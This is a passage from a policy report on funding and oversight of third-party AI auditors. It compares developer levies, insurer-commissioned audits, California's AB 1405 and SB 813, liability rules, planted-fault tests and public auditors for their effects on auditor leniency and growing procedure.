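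| Philanthropists | Removes pressure from fees but not from access | Reduces it while grants are limited |

**A levy on developers** would take a set share of each developer's revenue, regardless of which auditor it got or what the auditor found. Brundage and colleagues point out that even a small levy could pay for many more audits. If frontier developers had a combined annual revenue of $100 billion (an invented figure), a 0.1 per cent levy would raise $100 million a year, about twenty times what METR was seeking for each of its main lines of work in 2026.

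The levy only raises the money, so its effect on auditors' leniency depends on who spends it. Brundage and colleagues mention an industry body as one possibility. If developers controlled that body, it could choose auditors who were lenient with all of them, and no developer would have to shop around for a lenient auditor.

**A regulator's pool** is closest to the Gujarat experiment and has the best evidence that it reduces leniency, provided that the regulator chooses the auditors and checks their work. Its effect on procedure depends on how the regulator pays. A regulator with £2 million for 40 audits has an average of £50,000 for each, so it can't pay for more hours on one audit without cutting hours on another. If it pays for however many hours the auditor works, neither the auditor nor the developer has any reason to limit them.

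A fixed budget can also be too small. Auditors would then skimp on the work, as Gujarat's did when their fees didn't cover its cost, and only backchecks would reveal it. Officials who fear blame may still demand more documents when money is short, because the developer bears most of the cost of preparing them.

An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so Brundage and colleagues call insurers "natural principals", meaning they are well suited to commission audits. Two of Brundage's co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance. The argument is plausible, but a 2026 model shows that bearing the losses may not be enough to make insurers well suited to this role.

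*Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) considers professional firms, such as radiology groups and translation agencies, that use AI in their work. Some keep their staff skilled enough to catch the AI's mistakes, but clients can't tell which ones do. A firm can show that it is competent by promising to pay for mistakes it misses, because a competent firm expects to pay less often. An insurer covers part of that promise and can audit the skills of the firm's staff.

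In this model, an insurer acting alone never audits, however cheap the audit is. If it charges every firm a premium based on the average for the profession, competent firms pay too much. An audit would show that they deserve a lower premium, so the insurer would be paying to reduce its own income. With Bauer's illustrative numbers, an insurer that doesn't audit expects to pay out £26 in claims for every £100 it collects from a competent firm. A perfect audit would cut that £100 premium to about £33. If the insurer instead bases the premium only on firms that make the promise, all of which are competent, it would be paying for an audit that gives it no information it needs.

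The model makes strong assumptions:

- Firms are either competent or not, and everyone involved cares only about average gains and losses.
- There is one standard promise, and its terms are fixed before a firm knows which type it is.
- The insurer can't screen applicants, and clients learn nothing from its audit.
- Only competent firms end up making the promise.
- The method of setting premiums is given, so no rival insurer can use audits to offer competent firms a better price.

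The last two matter most here. A real insurer may end up covering a careless developer, which an audit could prevent. It may also lose careful developers to a rival that audits them and charges less. The model concerns firms that use AI, not firms that build it, so it doesn't refute Brundage and colleagues. It does show that an insurer will pay for an audit only if doing so raises its own profit. In the model, the insurer and the insured firm together would gain from some auditing, and clients would gain too. Bauer therefore suggests a disclosure or documentation standard for insurers' checks, so that those who benefit can pay for them.

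Insurers also care only about losses they might have to cover. Bauer reports that AI liability policies sold in 2025 and 2026 had eight-figure limits for each organisation, and that some general policies began to exclude generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that will pay at most $50 million has no financial reason to ask whether an accident would cost $1 billion or $100 billion. It also has little reason to look for bias against job applicants who will never sue. An insurer would not want to spend its own money on useless procedures, but it may still send the developer a long questionnaire, because that costs the insurer almost nothing.

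**Customers.** A hospital or bank that buys an AI system would suffer from its faults, so it should want an accurate audit. Evidence from credit ratings gives some support for this. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

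However, customers have trouble sharing the cost. If a hundred employers use Ferrand's software, each would prefer that another pay for the audit. If ten of them commission their own, Ferrand has to answer ten sets of questions about the same software, and the audits after the first one or two add work without any benefit. A group of customers could avoid this by buying one audit together. But customers who want a certificate only to protect themselves from blame would be no stricter than Ferrand in choosing an auditor.

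Philanthropic grants free an evaluator from depending on a developer's fees, but the evaluator still needs the developer's permission to see the models. A fixed grant also discourages the evaluator from adding needless steps to a project, because doing so leaves less money for the next one.

Philanthropy is also too small to pay for audits across the whole industry. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people, including those in government institutes, work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. Donors could achieve more by paying for experiments such as the Gujarat trial, in which outside funders rather than the factories paid the auditors.

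## Could oversight of auditors, liability or simpler rules keep procedure in check?

All the AI audit laws described so far leave the choice of auditor to the company being audited. As long as they do, governments will have to keep auditors honest by other means, such as inspecting them, licensing them or holding them liable for mistakes. Most of these safeguards are meant to prevent lenient audits. Several add procedure, and only a few would limit it directly.

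### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body, modelled on the PCAOB, to oversee AI auditors. Governments would approve its standards. It would inspect auditors, fine them for serious violations and withdraw accreditation from those that failed. Because it would be outside government, it could pay enough to compete for staff with the industry it oversees.

An oversight body's standards could be too rigid, which encourages box-ticking, or too loose, which encourages opinion shopping. Brundage and colleagues would therefore fix the goals of an audit and let the methods change. Inspectors would still have to judge whether a particular audit was good, and auditors will tailor their work to whatever the inspectors check. PCAOB inspectors mainly read the auditor's file, so auditors learned to fill it. Brundage and colleagues also mention a better method, in which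 a second auditor with the same access repeats the work.

If the body repeated one in ten of the £20,000 audits that companies like Ferrand buy, at the same price per audit, the average cost would rise by £2,000, or 10 per cent, and nine clients in ten would have no extra work. Repeating months of work inside a frontier developer would cost far more, and hardly anyone is qualified to do it, so the body could probably recheck only the most important steps there.

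This shortage of people also makes capture more likely. Auditors could capture the body if its inspectors came from audit firms and hoped to return to them, and developers could capture it if they provided most of its funding. Brundage and colleagues suggest varied funding and a board with many members from outside both industries. They also want several governments to share the power to appoint and remove board members. The SEC replaced nearly the whole PCAOB board, which shows why sharing that power might matter, though a body that answers to several governments may be slow to reach decisions. These measures would not increase the number of people who understand frontier models and have no ties to a developer.

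Until such a body exists, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of audit quality. These would show, for example, whether a report describes its methods well enough for someone with similar access to repeat them. The assessments need no new law, but raters paid by AI companies would have the same conflict of interest as the auditors they rate.

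### Registration in California, a study in Virginia

California's governor approved two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces, creates a public register of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit unless they have registered. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs for its AI to comply with state law. Registered auditors may not audit their own work, and their reports must list any important evidence they could not obtain.

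An auditor can register without passing a test of competence. It submits its contact details, any certificates it holds, a short description of its services and an account of its methods, with trade secrets removed. The state agency may investigate reports of misconduct and can strike an auditor off, but it doesn't have to inspect auditors or repeat their audits. The audit report goes to the client, and this law doesn't require anyone to publish it. If the client is happy with a lenient report, an employee of the auditor is the person most likely to complain. The law forbids auditors to silence or punish employees who report violations.

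Entry requirements tend to favour large firms, and this scheme's fees may too. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025), the agency expected an earlier version of the scheme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The law lets the agency charge fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 100 auditors shared $5 million equally, each would pay $50,000 a year, which would be a trivial expense for KPMG but a noticeable one for a start-up with six clients. Fees proportional to revenue would avoid this.

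The law also makes compliance easier for licensed accountants. If they follow their profession's standards, the law treats them as meeting its rules on independence and report content, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This spares accountants from following two sets of rules, but it means only their competitors have to learn a new set.

The second law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates an optional title for auditors. By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish criteria for designating auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks as "independent verification organizations". Companies don't have to hire one of these organisations to assess them, but if they do, the fee can't depend on the result. The law also has a rare provision to limit the growth of procedure. As far as practicable, the agency must let companies reuse reports they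 prepared for similar requirements, so that they don't pay for the same check twice.

An earlier version of the bill would have created a commission to write safety standards, the strictest of which would have required "demonstrable outcomes", according to a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (*SB 813*, 2026). The final law contains neither the commission nor that phrase. Technology trade associations had opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce argued that seven commissioners could not know enough about every use of AI.

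Business groups had also opposed AB 1405 in 2025, calling the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and asking for professional credentials and clear standards. The complaint was mostly fair, although credentials didn't keep Gujarat's pollution auditors honest. But the profession is unlikely to mature without clients, so lawmakers who wait for it to mature before requiring audits may wait a long time.

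Virginia has gone less far. Its HB 797 requires a legislative commission to study licensing AI auditors and recommend a bill, which lawmakers could consider in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition supports such laws and advised on the Illinois bill.

A draft bill in Congress would have a federal centre license auditors, and would require large frontier developers to hire one twice a year. These auditors would also judge whether a developer's safety framework was adequate, which Illinois doesn't require. That would make the audits more useful, though parts of a company that change slowly, such as its governance, may not need auditing twice a year.

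### Competing private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets". A government would set the outcomes it wants and license several private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator of its choice. The government would check the results and could withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients fell short.

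A city could try this with hiring software. It might require that swapping the names on otherwise identical résumés change the ranking in no more than 1 per cent of pairs. One private regulator might ask Ferrand for forty documents, while another asks for four and runs the test every night. If both meet the target, the second can charge less and win more clients. Competition would then reduce procedure, and the risk of losing their licences would discourage regulators from being lenient.

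This would work only if the city ran its own tests, as Bova and colleagues also assumed in their model. Where a government can't run such tests, companies may favour lenient regulators, much as New York drivers favoured lenient garages.

Catastrophic risks are the hardest case, because a government can't wait for disasters to happen before judging how well a regulator works. It would need a substitute measure, such as how often a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, and regulators could learn to satisfy that measure without reducing the danger. Threatening to withdraw a regulator's licence is also less effective when there are few regulators, since a government with only three may be unwilling to close one that serves half the market.

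An early version of SB 813 had some features of this proposal. Private organisations would have certified AI systems, and a legal presumption might have protected the developers of certified models in lawsuits, according to a bill tracker's summary, LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. That would have given developers a strong reason to look for the easiest certifier. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit but need not treat it as decisive. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns more generally that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

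### Making auditors pay for what they miss

Liability can make an auditor's profit depend on how much harm it prevents. In the earlier example, an undetected serious fault in Ferrand's software does £500,000 of damage to job applicants, and document review misses such a fault in 35 per cent of cases. Under strict liability, the auditor would have to pay for the damage however careful it had been. Even if only one missed fault in twenty led to a successful claim, document review would cost the auditor £8,750 on average (0.35 × 0.05 × £500,000), which is more than the £5,250 it gained by avoiding tests.

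Under a negligence rule, the auditor pays damages only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court accepts 100 hours of document review as reasonable, the auditor owes nothing, and its best defence is a detailed record of that review. In this example, a negligence rule is therefore more likely than strict liability to produce defensive paperwork.

Langenbucher nevertheless rejects strict liability for AI auditors, for several reasons:

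- Auditors usually examine one issue, such as bias, while the public may assume that they checked the whole system.
- Terms such as "fairness" and "explainability" have no settled meaning, so auditors and their insurers can't predict which claims will succeed.
- Unpredictable claims would also encourage wasteful checks.
- If auditors can't tell careful clients from careless ones, they will charge everyone for the average risk, and careful companies will pay too much.

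These are good reasons not to make a bias auditor pay for a security failure that nobody hired it to look for. They are weaker where the law specifies both the fault and the test for it, as it could for name swaps on résumés. Even there, strict liability might bankrupt a small firm and leave the applicants with little, because one successful claim for £500,000 would be 25 times the auditor's fee.

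Neither Germany nor the United States made auditors strictly liable to investors after its major accounting scandal. Germany did raise the caps on what auditors owe the companies that hire them, and removed the caps for gross negligence. So there is little experience to show whether strict liability would lead to better tests or just more caution.

Product certification shows how uncertain ordinary liability can be. TÜV Rheinland was the notified body that assessed Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone. A patient argued that surprise visits, or a look at invoices and delivery notes, would have exposed the fraud. The EU's highest court held in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make such checks, and left the question of damages to national law. German courts then cleared TÜV Rheinland, while French courts held it liable for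 the same work.

EU rules now require unannounced visits to manufacturers. These visits add procedure, but they are useful because a manufacturer can't easily prepare for a visit it doesn't expect. Requiring another signed declaration from the manufacturer would have cost less but probably caught nothing.

Instead of strict liability, Langenbucher wants auditors to publish their methods and report each client's result as a short certificate or score. Auditors would also need accreditation and have to meet independence rules like those for notified bodies. Each client would set up something like an audit committee, where engineers, lawyers and directors could learn to understand one another.

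Published methods would help outsiders recognise an audit that was unlikely to find much. Langenbucher accepts that auditors would lose trade secrets and that publication might entrench immature methods. But a bare score would also not show whether the auditor had applied its method honestly, so auditors could still be lenient. The new committee would add its own meetings and papers, which may be worthwhile at a bank but less so at a company of sixty people.

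Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors could face too much liability. An auditor has far less money than a frontier developer, and may refuse to examine the riskiest systems if the developer can sue it over an honest but damaging report. They suggest legal protection for auditors who follow established best practices, drafted so that victims still have someone to sue. Such protection would remove one reason for auditors to be lenient. But an auditor would need records to prove it had followed best practices, so the protection could also encourage paperwork.

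### Rules aimed at procedure itself

Lawmakers can specify a result and leave the method to the company. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, repeats the usual argument that such rules let companies look for the cheapest way to comply. If the law limited how often name swaps may change a ranking, Ferrand could drop any policy or committee that didn't help it meet the limit.

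Ferrand could also cheat by making its software ignore the names used in the test, so the auditor would have to keep changing them. Auditors can still be lenient when they measure outcomes, as the false pollution readings in Gujarat showed.

Planting known faults can show which audit steps are useful, and governments could also plant them to test auditors. Medical laboratories already take similar tests, in which they analyse samples whose contents the sender knows. California could send each auditor applying for registration a copy of a hiring system with ten planted faults. An auditor that found only two would fail, whatever certificates it held. But such a test would reveal incompetence better than leniency, because an auditor under examination has no client to please. To detect leniency, the state would have to plant faults in a real client's system, with the client's agreement but without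 telling the auditor.

*Automated Compliance* sketches a comparable test for software. In its example, a rule on exporting AI models that help people make pathogens would take effect only once there was an automated checker that missed at most 1 per cent of dangerous models, wrongly flagged at most 1 per cent of others, and cost at most $10,000 per model. These numbers are illustrative, but AB 1405 sets no error rate for human auditors, who need only describe the basis for any claims they make about their accuracy.

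Publishing audit reports can expose both distortions, and researchers have found signs of both in the European platform reports. But some employers in New York kept bad results private, and the European reports are too long for most readers. A standard one-page summary listing the tests run, the faults found, the hours worked and the fee would help. American listed companies already disclose their audit fees, which let researchers measure the effect of Section 404.

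Cost reviews and expiry dates put the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep a requirement. If a documentation rule lapsed after five years, its supporters would have to show what it had achieved, which they could do only if someone had collected evidence from the start, such as faults found or releases delayed. SB 813 requires the agency to review its criteria regularly, but neither California law has an expiry date or requires anyone to measure how many faults auditors miss.

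Expiry dates also carry risks. A precaution against a rare disaster will look useless in every year when none occurs, and each renewal gives lobbyists another chance to weaken a good rule. Lawmakers could reduce the first risk by asking whether a precaution works in drills rather than whether it has prevented a disaster. Any prediction of how expiry dates would affect AI audits is largely guesswork.

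Exemptions for small companies are easier to judge because the United States has tried them under Section 404. The exemptions brought savings but left weaknesses unrepaired, and they do nothing about waste at the companies still covered.

AI laws often set the threshold by the amount of computing used to train a model. According to *Automated Compliance*, training at the common threshold of 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $100 million in 2023. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies unless the law adds a test based on money, as Illinois's does. Neither measure fits hiring software well. Ferrand has only sixty people, but it may rank more applicants than a large employer that built its own tool. A threshold based on the number of applicants would match the possible harm more closely.

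### The case for public auditors

A government auditor doesn't need the company it audits to hire it again. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, to see when governments do the auditing themselves. The regimes included those for aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants.

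Public bodies were more involved where the risks were uncertain, outsiders could suffer serious harm, claims were costly to verify and the information was sensitive, and also where a few companies dominated the market. In aviation, public bodies help to design the checks, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies mainly supervise the auditors, because there are too many devices for officials to examine each one.

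Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in the most sensitive tests of advanced AI, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors could do most governance and security checks under public supervision. A jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of public staff for this.

The study doesn't measure whether any of the nine regimes works well. It assumes that auditing is effective when the type of auditor suits the risk, then infers what suits AI partly from what other industries do. Those industries' arrangements may owe as much to politics or history as to good design. The argument about sensitive information is still persuasive, because a developer may have good reasons not to show a dangerous model to several competing firms.

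Public auditors don't face pressure to please clients, but they can still be passive, as New York City's consumer agency was in enforcing the hiring law. They can also create too much procedure, even though they don't profit from it. American federal agencies, for example, must prepare an environmental impact statement before major projects. *Automated Compliance* cites a 2014 government report in which these statements took an average of 1,675 days. Officials fear blame and lawsuits too, and delays mostly hurt other people.

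The nuclear industry has close public oversight, yet special quality rules account for an estimated 23 per cent of the cost of concrete in its plants and 41 per cent of the cost of steel. Part of that spending may well improve safety, but public auditors evidently don't guarantee short procedures.

### Would cheap paperwork shrink procedure?

In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Georgetown University law professor Ohm (2025) predicts that AI will bring the cost of complying with most regulations close to zero. This includes the cost of interpreting rules, assessing risks and writing reports, but not the cost of changing a product. Much of what the EU AI Act requires from the makers of high-risk systems is documentation of this kind. Current models can already draft most of it, so the important question now is how companies and regulators respond to nearly free documents.

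The saving may be smaller than it sounds. *Automated Compliance* cites an estimate that the average firm spends 1.34 per cent of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. Software also can't replace a review that the law reserves for a company's board, or shorten a compulsory six-month wait before a release.

Cost is also one of the few things that now keep procedure from growing. If a risk assessment takes £1,000 of staff time, Ferrand will object to a rule that demands fifty of them. If software can write each one for £1, Ferrand may not object to five hundred, although its customers will probably learn no more from them than from fifty. Ohm warns that cheap compliance could lead to laws too complex for people to understand. If one AI system wrote the assessments and another read them, a company might satisfy a rule without any person learning about a risk.

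The most likely result is more documents and less human work on each. The market for SOC 2 reports has already moved in this direction. Auditors who bill by the hour would earn less from document review, but those who charge a fixed price could do a shallow audit even faster. A thick file would also no longer be a sign of care, so courts and customers might eventually ask for better evidence.

The Institute for Law & AI paper proposes that some rules take effect only when software can do most of the compliance work cheaply. This would protect both small and large companies from high costs. But the danger the rules address might arrive before the software, as the paper acknowledges, and the public would then have no protection when it most needed it.

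Cheaper testing is more promising than cheaper paperwork. AI systems can increasingly test other AI systems for flaws, so Ferrand could repeat its name-swap test after every update. But in the earlier example, the auditor avoided testing because it might lose the client over a serious finding, not because testing cost more. Lower prices won't remove that risk. A law would have to require the test and make sure someone other than the client sees the result.

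The table sets out how each safeguard would probably affect the two distortions.

| Safeguard | Leniency | Procedural growth | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight body | Reduces it, especially by repeating audits | Adds to it if inspectors mainly read files | Moderate, from financial auditing |
| Registration or licensing | Little effect without inspections | Adds some | Weak; credentials failed in Gujarat |
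| Regulatory markets | Reduce it only if governments can measure results | Reduce it | Weak; mostly theory |
| Strict liability | Reduces it where victims can sue | Uncertain | Weak; mostly theory |
| Negligence liability | Reduces it somewhat | Adds defensive paperwork | Weak |
| Outcome-based rules | Little effect without rechecks | Reduce it for measurable risks | Weak to moderate |
| Planted faults | Reveal it only if the auditor doesn't know | Show which steps are useless | Weak; plausible but untried in AI audits |
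| Published reports | Expose some of it | Expose some, but can grow long themselves | Moderate, with mixed results |
| Cost reviews and expiry dates | No direct effect | Reduce it, with some risk to useful rules | Weak |
| Small-firm exemptions | No effect on the audits that remain | Reduce it for exempt firms only | Moderate, from Section 404 |
| Public auditors | Remove the need to please clients | Uncertain | Weak; case studies that don't measure results |
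| Automated compliance | No effect by itself | More documents, fewer hours | Weak; mostly forecasts |
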